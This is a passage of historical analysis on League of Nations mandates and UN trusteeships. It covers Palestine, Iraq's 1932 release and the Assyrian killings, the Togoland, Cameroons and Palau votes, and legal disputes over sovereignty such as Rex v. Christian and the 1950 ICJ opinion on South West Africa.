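The Commission also weighed the needs of people outside Palestine. *The League of Nations and The White Paper of May 1939*, from the Center for Online Jewish Studies, reproduces a passage in which the Commission called the sufferings of Arabs and Jews "not comparable", because Arabs had vast spaces open to them in the Near East while the world was closing to Jews. Earlier in the session, Valentine Dannevig of Norway had asked about some 10,000 German Jewish children whom Britain had refused to admit. A British official explained that admitting them just before talks with Arab and Jewish leaders might have prejudiced the talks. The refugees' need was urgent, but the Commission's comparison treated Arabs as one people with land to spare. MacDonald had told Dannevig that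 independence for Arabs elsewhere did not satisfy the Arabs of Palestine.

### Rival beneficiaries and the missing court

A trustee with duties to rival groups can defend almost any decision as a duty to one of them. MacDonald told the Commission that Britain had continued large-scale immigration despite Arab protests partly "in the interests of the Arabs themselves", who would gain from economic growth and might come to accept the immigration. He then defended restricting immigration as a duty to the same people, and argued that it would also protect the national home, which Arab hostility endangered. Both policies could have been sincere. But Britain also had its own interests in the region, including the route to India through Suez, and an observer could not tell from the mandate's wording whether a decision was based on duty or strategy.

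A milder form of this problem often arises in private trusts. A will might leave the income from a fund to a widow for life and the capital to the children after her death. Risky investments that pay a high income would favour her, while growth stocks that pay no dividends would favour them. English law requires the trustee to be even-handed unless the will directs otherwise. A trustee who is unsure what the will means can ask a court for directions, and a court can replace one who shows favouritism.

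Neither Arabs nor Jews could ask the Permanent Court to interpret the Palestine mandate. The League Council could have requested an advisory opinion on whether the national home took priority, but it never did.

A court might have settled the meaning of "civil and religious rights", but it could not easily have reconciled the parties, because two peoples cannot both be the majority in one country. Partition was an attempt to divide the country between them, and it raised the question of whether anyone had the right to do so without the inhabitants' consent.

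In 1947, after Britain had handed the problem of Palestine to the United Nations, Arab delegations wanted the International Court of Justice to advise whether the UN could enforce partition without the consent of Palestine's people. A committee of the General Assembly rejected the request by 21 votes to 20. On 29 November the Assembly recommended separate Arab and Jewish states. The Jewish Agency accepted the plan, Arab leaders rejected it, and Britain refused to enforce a settlement without the agreement of both sides.

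In 1939 MacDonald assured the Commission that Britain would not give up responsibility until the national home's position was secure, and that the League would have the last word. When the mandate ended at midnight on 14 May 1948, the League no longer existed, and Britain did not transfer its authority to a successor government. Jewish leaders had declared the State of Israel that afternoon, and armies from neighbouring Arab states entered the next day. No Arab state emerged in Palestine, and about 700,000 Palestinian Arabs fled or were expelled during the fighting of 1947 to 1949.

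## Readiness for self-rule and release from the trust

In 1931, after Britain had decided to release Iraq, the League drew up its first test of whether a people could stand alone. Iraq was the only territory it released under that test. The United Nations later relied mostly on fixed dates and on plebiscites, in which inhabitants chose between options that others had written.

### What the three classes measured

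Class B and Class C mandates differed little for the people living under them. Both gave the mandatory full power to make laws and run the administration, and both prohibited the slave trade and military bases. The Class B mandates for Togoland and the Cameroons even let the mandatory govern the land as an integral part of its own territory, as in Class C. The main difference was that Class B mandates guaranteed equal trading opportunities to other League members, while Class C mandates did not.

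In Class A mandates, by contrast, the mandatory was supposed to advise a people already provisionally independent. Iraq had its own king and ministers, though British advisers worked alongside them. But the Palestine mandate gave Britain full powers of legislation and administration, and the French high commissioners in Syria and Lebanon could overrule local governments and suspended Lebanon's constitution in 1932 and Syria's in 1939.

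The division between Class A and the other mandates partly reflected real differences in experience. Arabs from the Ottoman provinces had sat in the parliament at Constantinople and served as judges, officers and governors. They also had an army that fought beside the Allies and a spokesman at the Paris peace conference, Emir Faisal, a son of King Hussein of the Hejaz. It is hard to tell how much of their higher status came from their experience and how much from their usefulness in the war.

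The line between Classes B and C is easier to judge. None of Article 22's grounds for Class C, such as small size or remoteness, concerns whether people can govern themselves. Samoa, where mission schools had taught most people to read, went into Class C because New Zealand wanted it. Ruanda and Urundi, old kingdoms with courts and chiefs, went into Class B under Belgium. In these cases, as with Australia and New Guinea, the class reflected the terms the claimant could get.

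### What Syrians asked for in 1919

In 1919 Wilson proposed an Allied commission to find out which mandatory, if any, the former Ottoman communities wanted. Britain and France declined to take part, so he sent two Americans, the college president Henry King and the manufacturer Charles Crane.

Between 10 June and 21 July they visited 36 towns in Palestine, Syria, Lebanon and Cilicia, received 442 delegations and collected 1,863 petitions. The King-Crane Commission's *The King-Crane Report* (1922) gives the counts:

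- 1,500 petitions asked for a united Syria that included Palestine;
- 1,370 asked for absolute independence;
- 1,350 opposed the Zionist program;
- 1,129 named the United States as first choice if there had to be a mandatory or outside helper, against 274 for France and 70 for Britain;
- 1,033 protested against Article 22 itself.

Of the 1,129 petitions that preferred the United States, 1,064 asked for its "assistance", not a mandate. The reference article *King–Crane Commission (1919)* explains that people saw a mandate as colonial rule in disguise. The Syrian General Congress, an assembly of delegates from across the region, objected to Article 22 in a July resolution that the Wilson Center reproduces. It argued that Syrians were no less developed than the Bulgarians, Serbs, Greeks and Romanians had been when they became independent, and none of those nations had been required to go through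 tutelage first.

The commissioners acknowledged that the petitions were an imperfect measure of public opinion. Propaganda agents had helped to write some of them, many used identical wording, and a few carried forged or repeated signatures. The zone under Arab military administration, where Faisal's supporters were strongest, had about 46 percent of the estimated population but produced 62 percent of the petitions. Its share of the signatures, about 42 percent, was closer to its share of the population. The commissioners also met people who spoke frankly despite evident fear, and papers published by the US State Department record no good evidence of violence or imprisonment meant to influence testimony. The flaws in the petitions could have shifted the percentages considerably, but they are unlikely to have turned a majority for France into a four-to-one preference for the United States.

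The King-Crane Commission (1919) recommended one mandate for the whole of Syria, preferably American. The mandate should have a limited term, and the League should set the expiry date in light of the annual reports. The commission also recommended a mandate for Iraq, which its members had not visited.

The report reached an ailing Wilson in August 1919, according to *A forgotten vision for Middle East peace*, from the Institute of Current World Affairs, which Crane later founded. It had no visible effect on the settlement. In March 1920 the Congress proclaimed Faisal king. The Supreme Council gave Syria to France in April, and French troops took Damascus in July and expelled him. The American trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* first made the report public in December 1922, printing it as a "suppressed" document. By then the League Council had approved the mandates for Palestine and Syria.

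The petitions show what people wanted, not whether they could have run a state. But Syria was a Class A mandate, the class with the strongest claim to consultation, and its mandatory was France, which most petitioners had singled out for criticism.

### Iraq and the five conditions

Britain initiated Iraq's release from its mandate. In 1927 it promised to support Iraq's admission to the League in 1932 if the country made satisfactory progress. Iraqi nationalists disliked the condition, and Britain dropped it on 4 November 1929. The American journal article *The Proposed Termination of the Iraq Mandate* described the "unusual spectacle" of a great power trying to convince sceptical outsiders that its own dependency was ready for self-rule.

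Britain had good reasons to judge Iraq ready for self-rule. A treaty of alliance, signed on 30 June 1930 and due to take effect when Iraq joined the League, let Britain keep air bases in Iraq and move troops through the country in wartime for 25 years. The bases protected the air route to India and the region's oil. Ending the mandate on these terms also spared British taxpayers much of the cost of governing Iraq.

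The Permanent Mandates Commission drew up its conditions in June 1931, a year after Britain had signed the treaty, and applied them that autumn. It called readiness "above all a question of fact" and wanted evidence of social conditions and civic spirit as well as institutions. Its special report, in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931), contains a finding on each condition.

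| Condition | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A settled government that can keep essential services running | Britain's statement that Iraq met the condition, though its administration was not perfect | The Commission had no information to the contrary and accepted the assumption |
| Ability to maintain its territory and independence | Iraq's forces could not repel a foreign aggressor, but League membership and the British alliance would bring help | Met, if Iraq entered the League when the mandate ended |
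| Ability to keep the peace throughout the territory | Britain's statement that the army and police could cope with anything reasonably foreseeable | The Commission again had no information to the contrary and accepted the assumption |
| Enough money for normal government needs | Sound current finances and considerable resources, but untested credit and a new currency not yet in circulation | Probably met; no opinion on the solidity of the financial system |
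| Laws and courts that give equal and regular justice to all | Existing courts, which Britain agreed needed improvement, and a judicial agreement of March 1931 | Met, subject to improvements and to guarantees at least as strong as that agreement |

The Commission admitted that it had never been able to observe Iraq at first hand. It worked from British reports, British answers to its questions, and petitions on which Britain had commented. For two of the five conditions, the only evidence named in the finding came from the government that wanted release. The independence condition also became easier to meet, since Iraq could rely on a British alliance to satisfy it. In the spring of 1932, Iraqi troops needed British aircraft to put down a Kurdish revolt at Barzan, which casts doubt on the finding about public order.

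The Commission's members were uneasy about ending Iraq's mandate. They wrote that they could not have contemplated it without a declaration by the British representative, who had said that if Iraq proved unworthy of confidence, "the moral responsibility" must rest with his government. He did not specify anything Britain would have to do. The Commission also accepted the British view that a country did not need an ideal administration to be released. This standard was sensible, since few League members had an ideal administration, but nobody applied it to Syria or Palestine.

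The Commission also wanted guarantees from Iraq. Most of these protected outsiders: foreigners in the courts, missionaries, creditors, and holders of rights acquired under the mandate. Iraq was also to protect racial, linguistic and religious minorities. Minorities could petition the League, any member of the Council could raise a violation, and a legal dispute could go to the Permanent Court. Kurds in Iraq and a London committee for Iraq's non-Muslim minorities had already sent petitions, which the Commission considered at the same session.

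The Permanent Mandates Commission examined Iraq's treaty with Britain and called some of its provisions "somewhat unusual", but concluded that they did not explicitly infringe Iraq's independence. The Assembly admitted Iraq to the League on 3 October 1932. In 1941, in a dispute that began over troop movements under the treaty, British forces invaded Iraq and brought down its government. The League's final resolution in 1946 still described Iraq as having reached "complete independence".

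### The killing of the Assyrians

The minority guarantees failed within a year. The Assyrians were a Christian people, many of them refugees from the mountains of south-eastern Turkey. Britain had recruited Assyrian men into the Levies, a local force under British officers, and had used them against Arabs and Kurds. Many Iraqis therefore saw the Assyrians as agents of a foreign power. Before the mandate ended, Assyrian leaders had asked the League to let their people leave Iraq or settle together with some autonomy, but the League had granted neither request.

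In the summer of 1933 several hundred armed Assyrians crossed from Iraq into Syria to look for a home. When they returned in August, they clashed with Iraqi troops. The army and tribal irregulars then killed Assyrian villagers who had taken no part in the fighting, including more than 300 people at Simele. Estimates of total deaths range from about 600 to 3,000. Crowds in Baghdad welcomed the soldiers as heroes.

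The League Council set up a committee to resettle the Assyrians outside Iraq. The committee considered Brazil and British Guiana. Several thousand Assyrians eventually moved to the Khabur valley in French-ruled Syria, but most stayed in Iraq.

The killings are strong evidence that the test of 1931 was too weak, but weaker evidence that a longer mandate would have protected the Assyrians. British control might well have prevented a massacre while it lasted. But British recruitment of Assyrians had also made them more hated, and each extra year of recruitment could have increased the danger they faced when Britain left.

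### Setting a date instead

Article 76(b) of the UN Charter tied the goal of self-government or independence to what "may be appropriate" to each territory's circumstances and its people's "freely expressed wishes". The Charter did not specify who would decide what was appropriate, and most trusteeship agreements set no deadline.

Somaliland was the exception because its trusteeship had a fixed end date. Italy wanted its former colony back, many Somalis objected, and in November 1949 the General Assembly allowed Italy to return for only ten years. The ten years began in December 1950, when the Assembly approved the trusteeship agreement, and Somalia became independent on 1 July 1960, five months early. A UN advisory council of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines sat in Mogadishu during the Italian administration, but nobody had to certify that the Somalis were ready. With the date already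 set, Italy had reason to train officials quickly and nothing to gain by disputing their progress.

Somalia became independent with few graduates and no agreed way to write its main language. Its elected governments lasted until an army coup in 1969, and the state collapsed in 1991. The collapse does not prove that ten years of trusteeship was too short, as some would argue, because dictatorship, Cold War arms supplies and a war with Ethiopia came first, and no one has shown that more Italian rule would have prevented them. The case does show that a trustee will leave on time when it has accepted a deadline as a condition of getting the territory.

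By 1960 newly independent states had enough votes in the General Assembly to challenge the idea that a territory had to be ready for independence before receiving it. Forty-three African and Asian countries sponsored the text that became Resolution 1514, according to the United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*. The Assembly declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It adopted the resolution on 14 December by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions. Of the five states that still administered trust territories, New Zealand voted in favour, while Australia, Belgium, Britain and the United States abstained.

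The word "pretext" could allow for an honest finding that a territory was unprepared. The fifth paragraph leaves little room for such a finding, because it calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples concerned "without any conditions or reservations". The administering powers replied that circumstances differed too much for one rule. Britain pointed out that 29 of its territories had fewer than a million people each and 14 had fewer than 100,000, so their inhabitants had to think carefully about what kind of independence would suit them. Australia cited the extreme physical difficulties of New Guinea. The American delegate said it was not enough to liquidate the old order without planning for what would replace it.

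The speakers made reasonable points about small or divided territories, but they did not propose that anyone else judge when the planning was complete. The Assembly was also cautious about dates. It rejected a Soviet amendment that would have required independence everywhere by the end of 1961, by 47 votes to 29, with 22 abstentions.

As an Assembly resolution, 1514 did not by itself bind governments, and Australia kept New Guinea for almost fifteen more years. But after 1960 a colonial power could no longer cite a shortage of schools or officials to justify delaying independence without appearing to defy a rule that no state had voted against.

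### Votes in Togoland and the Cameroons

In the two West African territories under British trusteeship, voters helped decide the terms of release. Britain governed each together with a neighbouring colony, Togoland with the Gold Coast and the Cameroons with Nigeria, and both colonies were about to become independent. No ballot offered voters a separate state.

| Vote | First option | Second option |
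|---|---|---|
| British Togoland, May 1956 | Union with an independent Gold Coast: 93,365 | Separation from the Gold Coast and continued trusteeship: 67,422 |
| Northern Cameroons, November 1959 | Join Nigeria at its independence: about 42,800 | Decide later: about 70,500 |
| Northern Cameroons, February 1961 | Join Nigeria: about 146,300 | Join the Republic of Cameroon: about 97,700 |
| Southern Cameroons, February 1961 | Join Nigeria: about 97,700 | Join the Republic of Cameroon: about 233,600 |

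The United Nations' *The Future of Togoland under British Administration* describes the territory's alternative to union with the Gold Coast as continued trusteeship until its political future was decided. The choice mattered to the Ewe, a people whom colonial borders had divided between British Togoland, French Togoland and the Gold Coast. Many Ewe wanted to reunite, and union with the Gold Coast would put an international border through their homeland. The United Nations' *Plebiscite in British Togoland* records majorities for continued trusteeship in two southern districts. The whole territory nevertheless joined Ghana, because the General Assembly had asked what the majority of all its inhabitants wanted.

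The UN General Assembly's *The future of Togoland under British administration* notes the UN commissioner's finding that the vote took place in an atmosphere of "freedom, impartiality and fairness". That finding concerned how the vote was conducted, not which options voters had. In French Togoland, 72 percent voted that October for autonomy under France over continued trusteeship. According to the University of Central Arkansas' *French Togoland (1946-1960)*, the Assembly rejected this result because voters could not choose independence. British Togolanders could not choose a separate state either, but union would make them citizens of an independent country. The Assembly apparently cared more about ending colonial rule than about letting each territory choose its own borders.

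In the Cameroons, the UN treated the north and south as separate units. Britain expected the north to join Nigeria and was surprised when northern voters chose in 1959 to postpone the decision. Only men could vote that year. In 1961 the north voted again, this time with women voting and no option to postpone, and chose to join Nigeria.

Politicians in the Southern Cameroons disagreed about joining Nigeria, and some wanted a further period of trusteeship that might have led to a separate state. Britain doubted that such a small territory could support itself financially, and many African governments opposed breaking the continent into smaller countries. The Assembly therefore offered voters only two options, neither of which was a separate state. These concerns were serious enough to justify warning voters about a separate state, but not excluding it from the ballot.

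The way the UN divided the territory also decided the outcome. If it had counted the 1961 votes together, the Republic of Cameroon would have won all of it, by about 331,000 to 244,000. Cameroon protested the loss of the north and took the matter to the International Court, which in 1963 declined to rule on its claim. In the former Southern Cameroons, an armed movement has fought since 2017 for a separate state, and its supporters often point out that the 1961 vote did not offer that option. A separatist movement in the former British Togoland disputes the 1956 vote, though some of its claims, such as a fifty-year limit on the union with Ghana, have no basis in the historical record.

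The votes in both territories were broadly free, but voters had limited options. A plebiscite takes the final decision away from the trustee, though whoever writes the question still controls much of the result.

### Palau's eight votes

In Palau, the last trust territory, the inhabitants themselves held up release. The United States wanted to end the trusteeship through a Compact of Free Association, under which Palau would govern itself and receive American money while the United States controlled its defence. The UN had accepted free association as a form of self-government in 1960, provided the people chose it freely.

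Palau's constitution, in force since 1981, prohibited nuclear weapons in its territory unless three-quarters of voters agreed. The United States would not confirm or deny which of its ships carried them, so Palau's courts held that the Compact needed a three-quarters majority. Palauans voted on it seven times between 1983 and 1990, and each time between 60 and 73 percent approved it, short of the threshold.

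Palau's voters were under considerable pressure to approve the Compact. In 1987 the government put about 900 employees on leave for lack of money, and the Compact's supporters pushed through an amendment to lower the share of votes needed for approval. Opponents challenged the amendment in court but withdrew their case after arson attacks and a killing. Others revived the case, and the courts struck the amendment down in 1988. Voters lowered the threshold by a valid procedure in 1992 and approved the Compact with 68 percent in November 1993. Palau became a self-governing state on 1 October 1994.

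Defenders of the United States point out that most Palauans voted for the Compact every time. Critics reply that repeating a vote until it passes wears down opponents, and that a poor territory could hardly refuse the only offer that came with funding. Both arguments have merit. Like Britain in Iraq, the United States tied release to an agreement that preserved its military rights, though it did not claim that Palauans were unready for self-rule. Unlike the Iraqis, Palauans had a constitutional rule that let a minority of voters delay the agreement for a decade.

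### Who should judge readiness

The main objection to a test of readiness is that the power that gains most from delay also judges whether the territory is ready. A mandatory power that neglected a territory's schools could later cite the shortage of trained people as a reason to stay. The same problem arises whenever outsiders make self-rule conditional on reforms and also certify whether the reforms have been made, as with the conditions set for Palestinian self-rule in 2025.

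Iraq complicates this objection. Britain, the mandatory power, had an interest in releasing Iraq, which led it to assess the country's readiness generously. A government in Britain's position is therefore a poor judge of readiness whether its interest favours delay or release, and a rule against delay does not prevent premature release. An independent body with its own inspectors would have been a better judge.

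Defenders of delay usually reply that early release can abandon minorities to a hostile majority or army. The Assyrians are the strongest example. But trustees did not reliably protect minorities either. In Ruanda, violence against the Tutsi minority began in November 1959, while Belgium still governed under UN supervision. Belgian officials replaced many Tutsi chiefs with Hutu ones during the upheaval, and more than 100,000 Tutsi had fled by independence in 1962.

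The danger to minorities is a better reason to keep protecting them after release than to postpone release indefinitely, since the majority also has a claim to govern itself. Iraq promised in 1932 to protect its minorities, but no state had a duty to use force if it broke that promise. Britain still had aircraft in Iraq in August 1933 but did not use them to stop the Iraqi army.

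## Where sovereignty over a mandate lay

Sovereignty is the supreme legal authority over a territory, including the right to keep it or give it away. Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost sovereignty over the mandated territories, but neither the Covenant nor the mandates named a new holder. In a secret memorandum of March 1919, Lord Milner, the British colonial secretary, left the question of where sovereignty would reside to lawyers, who never agreed on an answer.

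### What depended on the answer

A sovereign mandatory could have annexed its territory, ceded it to another state, made the inhabitants its nationals, taken over the public land and tried rebels for treason. Whether the mandatory was sovereign also affected trade. Britain could not get its usual treaty terms for goods from Tanganyika, nor could South Africa for goods from South West Africa. Quincy Wright, an American professor of international law, reports in *Status of the Inhabitants of Mandated Territory* (1924) that the Permanent Mandates Commission sided with the other treaty parties. It considered a mandated territory a distinct entity in international law, so a mandatory's treaties did not automatically cover it.

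The first long argument was about nationality. In September 1920 Smuts, by then South Africa's prime minister, told the German settlers of South West Africa that its relations with South Africa amounted to "annexation in all but name". J. B. M. Hertzog, his main opponent, accepted this description but objected to the arrangement. *South-West Africa*, a Press Association dispatch of June 1921, reports Hertzog telling parliament that annexation under the name of a mandate was a "scandalous international fraud". In October 1921 William Rappard, the League official in charge of mandates, warned the Commission that letting a mandatory impose its nationality would strengthen this charge.

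Belgium wanted to make the people of Ruanda-Urundi Belgian nationals, arguing that this would protect them. It dropped the idea after Rappard pointed out that Belgian nationality might weaken their right to petition the League. In April 1923 the League Council resolved that the native inhabitants of Class B and C mandates had a status distinct from that of the mandatory's nationals. The mandatory could not naturalize them as a group, though individuals could choose naturalization.

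The Council then let South Africa make the territory's Germans citizens as a group, provided each of them could refuse. South Africa's figures for 1921 show 19,400 Europeans, about 7,900 of them German, and an estimated 177,000 Africans. Its representative, Sir Edgar Walton, had argued that nobody could govern the territory unless the Germans became citizens and took part in its government. He made no such argument about the Africans. The 1923 resolution protected them from absorption into South Africa but gave them no other citizenship.

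### Six rival answers

Wright's *Sovereignty of the Mandates* (1923) used Rappard's description of the mandates as a compromise between annexation and international administration to explain why lawyers found them so awkward. Wright's 1930 book, *Mandates Under the League of Nations*, listed more than six hundred publications on mandates, all from the previous twelve years. Smith's *Sovereignty under the League of Nations Mandates* (2019) finds that jurists disagreed over whether sovereignty lay with the victorious powers, the League or the peoples of the territories. Some writers placed it with the mandatory, and Wright placed it with the mandatory and the League Council together. The British judge Arnold McNair wrote in *Separate Opinion by Sir Arnold McNair* (1950) that nobody was sovereign for the time being.

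| Holder of sovereignty | Who argued for it | Main argument | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal Allied powers | Rappard, whom Wright cites for this view; the United States relied on a version of it in 1921 to claim a say in the mandates | Germany renounced its colonies in their favour | They received the colonies only to place them under mandate, and Turkey's peace treaty of 1923 did not name them as recipients of the Arab lands |
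| The League | The German jurists Walther Schücking and Hans Wehberg | Mandatories governed on its behalf and reported to it | It was an association of states with no territory or subjects, and it had not chosen the mandatories |
| The mandatory | Rolin, in a Belgian law journal in 1920 | It made the laws, ran the courts and collected the taxes | Nobody had ceded the territory to it |
| The mandatory, acting with the Council's consent | Wright | Together they could settle the status of the land and its people | Half of this sovereign would vanish if the League did |
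| The inhabitants | J. Stoyanovsky, in a general study of mandates in 1925 | Tutelage stops a people from using its sovereignty but does not take it away | They could use none of its powers, and Article 22 provisionally recognized only the Class A communities as independent nations |
| Nobody for the time being | McNair | The old idea of sovereignty does not fit the new system | It does not identify who may speak for the territory in the meantime |

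Wright judged where sovereignty lay by how governments behaved. In the disputes over nationality, South Africa asked the Council for permission, and the Council insisted on its right to give or refuse it. This is good evidence of who could change a territory's status but weaker evidence of who was entitled to the territory, since two parties can agree to dispose of something that belongs to a third.

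### The treason trial of Jacobus Christian

The Bondelzwarts were a herding people in the arid south of South West Africa. By 1922 they had long-standing grievances against the South African administration over a dog tax, cattle-branding rules and lost land. *High Treason* (Gordon, 2022) recounts that the administration sent some 400 men against them with machine guns, cannon and aeroplanes. These forces killed more than 115 men, women and children and lost two of their own.

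Jacobus Christian stood trial for high treason in May 1923. The Bondelzwarts treated him as their chief, although South Africa had refused to recognize him. The judge found no proof that he had usurped the chieftaincy or conspired to make war. The prosecution withdrew several other charges, one of them after evidence emerged that a police sergeant had used coercion in the investigation. But Christian admitted bearing arms against the government, and the judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

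On appeal, Christian argued that he could not have committed treason. In Roman-Dutch law, which South Africa applied, treason was a crime against *majestas*, the supreme authority of a power that acknowledges no superior, and a mandatory had the League above it. South Africa's highest court decided *Rex v. Christian* on 30 November 1923, though lawyers usually date the case to 1924, when it appeared in the law reports.

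The judges accepted much of this argument. They agreed that the government of South West Africa was not fully sovereign, but found no other sovereign. Germany had renounced the territory without ceding it to anyone, because neither side had intended a cession. In support, the court noted that states receiving ceded German land had to take on part of Germany's pre-war debt, while mandatories did not. The Allied powers held the territory only to arrange a mandate, and the League had no territory or subjects of its own.

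The court still upheld the conviction. The mandate gave South Africa full power to legislate and administer, subject only to the limits it had accepted and to some outside supervision. The court called this power internal *majestas* and held that it was enough to support a charge of treason.

The court divided sovereignty into an internal and an external part, so each side could quote the part that favored it. The Press Association's *Mandatory's Power* appeared under the headline "Sovereignty of South Africa upheld", but the judges had been more guarded. One of them, Jacob de Villiers, wrote that South Africa did not hold the territory as absolute property, but as a trustee holds the property of a beneficiary or a guardian that of a ward.

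Wright saw nothing strange in the result, because American states can punish treason against themselves although they are not sovereign under international law, and an occupying army can punish inhabitants for "war treason". If he was right, Christian's conviction proves little about who was sovereign, but it does show how one-sided an inhabitant's legal position was. Christian owed allegiance to King George V through the South African government, yet he was not a South African national and had no vote for the parliament that governed him. Smuts ordered his release in 1924 as part of a general amnesty.

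### Railways "in full dominium"

In July 1923 the Commission learned that an Act of the South African parliament had transferred the former German state railways and harbours in South West Africa to South Africa "in full dominium", meaning full ownership. Walton and Major Herbst, a senior official from the territory, told the Commission that German state property had passed to the mandatory under the peace treaty.

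The chairman replied that the Act contradicted Article 257 of the Treaty of Versailles, which transferred German state property to a mandatory only "in its capacity as such". He asked what would happen to the railways if another state took over the mandate. Walton answered that no mandatory could run railways it did not own. South Africa had built 400 miles of the line itself, he said, and would want its money back if it left. Pierre Orts of Belgium noticed that this undermined the claim of ownership, since an owner who leaves keeps the property and needs no compensation. By asking for repayment, Walton was describing South Africa as a manager who had spent money on someone else's railway.

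Daniël van Rees, the Dutch member, gave the Commission a report on state lands at the same session. He concluded that the mandatory was "merely the governor of the territory which does not belong to it". He argued that full powers of government did not prove sovereignty, because the Dutch and British East India companies had once held similar powers without being sovereign. Under his theory, if a mandate changed hands, the new mandatory would receive the land and public works along with the territory, and the old one would have no title to them. The Commission questioned South Africa's claim to the railways and France's treatment of public land in Togoland and the Cameroons as the state's private domain, but put off a final decision on public land.

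Walton had a fair practical point, since a government has less reason to build if it might lose its investment. A right to repayment would have met this concern without giving South Africa ownership. South Africa wanted ownership as well, which suggests that it did not expect to leave.

South Africa went further in a 1926 boundary agreement with Portugal, which described South Africa as possessing sovereignty over South West Africa, subject to the mandate. The Commission reported the ambiguity to the Council. According to a ministerial answer in the British parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 April 1930 vol 237 cc2519-20W*, 1930), the Council unanimously took the view that sovereignty in the traditional sense did not reside in the mandatory, but it did not say where sovereignty did reside.

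### Japan leaves the League and keeps the islands

Japan announced in March 1933 that it would leave the League and formally left two years later, but it kept its mandate over the Pacific islands north of the equator. It argued that it had received the islands from the Allied powers in 1919, before the League existed, so League membership was not a condition of holding them. Critics could reply that Article 22 required a mandatory to govern on the League's behalf, an odd role for a state that had left the League. League members and the great powers considered transferring the mandate but found the idea impractical.

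The League never demanded the islands back after Japan gave notice that it was leaving, though it could have done so if it had been sovereign. Japan kept sending the League annual reports on its rule for several years after giving notice, which it would not have owed if it had been sovereign itself. The theory that the Allied powers were sovereign fits Japan's own argument best, although those powers never met to decide whether Japan should keep the islands.

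The episode is poor evidence for any of the theories. The other governments stayed silent because removing Japan would have meant a war that none of them wanted to fight over the islands. Meanwhile, Japan was changing the territory in ways a later legal ruling could not easily undo. By 1935 more than 50,000 Japanese lived there, about as many as the islanders.

### The International Court's answer in 1950

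When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa was seeking international agreement to incorporate South West Africa. The UN General Assembly refused, and in December 1949 it asked the International Court of Justice what the territory's status was. South Africa argued that a mandate was like a contract of agency in private law, and that this one had lapsed because the League, as principal, no longer existed. On this view, South Africa was free to treat the territory as a domestic matter.

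In *International Status of South-West Africa* (11 July 1950), the International Court of Justice rejected the comparison with mandates in national law, which it said had only the name in common with this one. It held that the mandate was an international institution that existed "in the interest of the inhabitants of the territory, and of humanity in general". Its creation had not involved "any cession of territory or transfer of sovereignty" to South Africa, which was to administer the territory but did not own it.

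The Court also found South Africa's position contradictory because it claimed the rights the mandate gave it while denying the duties. South Africa governed the territory only under the mandate's authority, so if the mandate had lapsed, that authority had lapsed too. The judges disagreed over whether the UN had inherited the League's supervision, but they agreed unanimously that South Africa could not change the territory's status without the UN's consent. This is close to Wright's 1924 formula, with the UN in place of the League Council, although the Court used it to settle who could change the territory's status and did not say that South Africa and the UN together held sovereignty.

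McNair agreed with these conclusions but gave his own reasons. He thought the English trust was a better guide than agency, so long as lawyers borrowed its principles and not its detailed rules. A trustee may not absorb trust property into his own estate, and a mandatory similarly had a "limited title", with only the powers it needed for its task. McNair wrote that sovereignty over a mandated territory was "in abeyance" and would "revive and vest in the new State" if the inhabitants gained recognition as an independent state.

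McNair cited the Åland Islands in the Baltic to show that such an arrangement could outlast relations between the states that made the treaty. In 1856 Russia had promised Britain and France not to fortify the islands. In 1920 a commission of jurists found that the promise still held and that Sweden could rely on it without having signed it. The commission reasoned that the powers had given the islands a lasting status in the general interest of Europe. McNair argued that the mandates, which thirty states had helped to create, were a stronger case.

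His view explains most of what had puzzled lawyers since 1919. A mandatory could punish rebels because keeping order was part of its task. It could run the railways without owning them, but it could not annex the territory or hand it to another state. Its duties could continue after the League ended or after it left the League. He had some support from national courts with no obvious reason to understate their own governments' powers. Besides the *Christian* judgment, he quoted the High Court of Australia, which held in a 1937 extradition case that New Guinea was not part of the King's dominions.

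### The inhabitants' own title

McNair's word "revive" implies that someone had been sovereign before, but he does not say who. He can hardly have meant that German sovereignty would return in an African state. If he meant the authority of the peoples Germany had conquered, there were several of them, including the Herero, the Bondelzwarts and other Nama groups, and they had never formed one state within these borders. The timing also depended on other governments, since recognition comes from them. Until then the inhabitants had what the Court called a right to have the territory administered according to the mandate's rules, which is a right to decent government but not to the country itself.

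The Commission and South Africa argued over who had inherited the German state's property, but that question also left out the earlier loss of African land, which Germany had taken after the risings of 1904 to 1906. Herbst told the Commission in 1923 that Africans had asked for their old lands back but could not have them, because private farmers had bought the land. No African in the territory owned land privately, because a German law prohibited it and South Africa had not repealed that law.

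The Bondelzwarts had lost most of their land even earlier. Gordon writes that a company obtained a concession over some 67,000 square kilometres of their territory in 1889, and that a 1906 treaty left them with about 1,860. A local missionary reported that the Bondelzwarts believed they had only rented the land out.

None of the six theories of sovereignty would by itself have returned farms to the inhabitants, because a change of sovereign does not normally cancel private titles. Sovereignty would, however, have let the inhabitants change the land law. They had no such power if sovereignty was in abeyance or held jointly by the mandatory and the League. When Namibia gained sovereignty at independence in 1990, white owners still held most of the commercial farmland.

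## Supervision by report and questioning: the Permanent Mandates Commission

The state that governed a mandate, called the mandatory, had to report to the League every year, regardless of who held sovereignty over the territory. In August 1920 the League Council had to decide whether to check only that a mandatory had stayed within its powers, or also to ask whether it had used them well and in the inhabitants' interests. According to the League of Nations history of 1945, the Council chose the wider test, but its rapporteur warned that it would need "extreme prudence" to avoid making the mandatory's task harder. The Permanent Mandates Commission, which did the detailed work, tried to apply the wider test with that prudence until its last session in December 1939.

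### The path of one annual report

The Commission got most of its information from the mandatories' own reports, so it tried to influence what they covered. At its first session, in 1921, it wrote one questionnaire for Class B mandates and another for Class C. In 1926 it produced a longer list, with questions about how much tax the government took from the native population and how much it spent on their welfare. The Commission also asked about practices close to slavery, such as buying children under the guise of adoption. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, complained to the Council that year that such detailed inquiries would shift authority from the mandatory to the Commission.

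Belgium's report on Ruanda-Urundi for 1922 went through the usual steps. The dates come from the League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923) and *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 July 1923 | Twenty copies of the report reach the League's Secretariat |
| 24 July | The Commission holds a first discussion in private |
| 30 July | Pierre Forthomme, a member of the Belgian parliament, answers the Commission's questions as Belgium's accredited representative |
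| 6 August | Members settle their observations in private |
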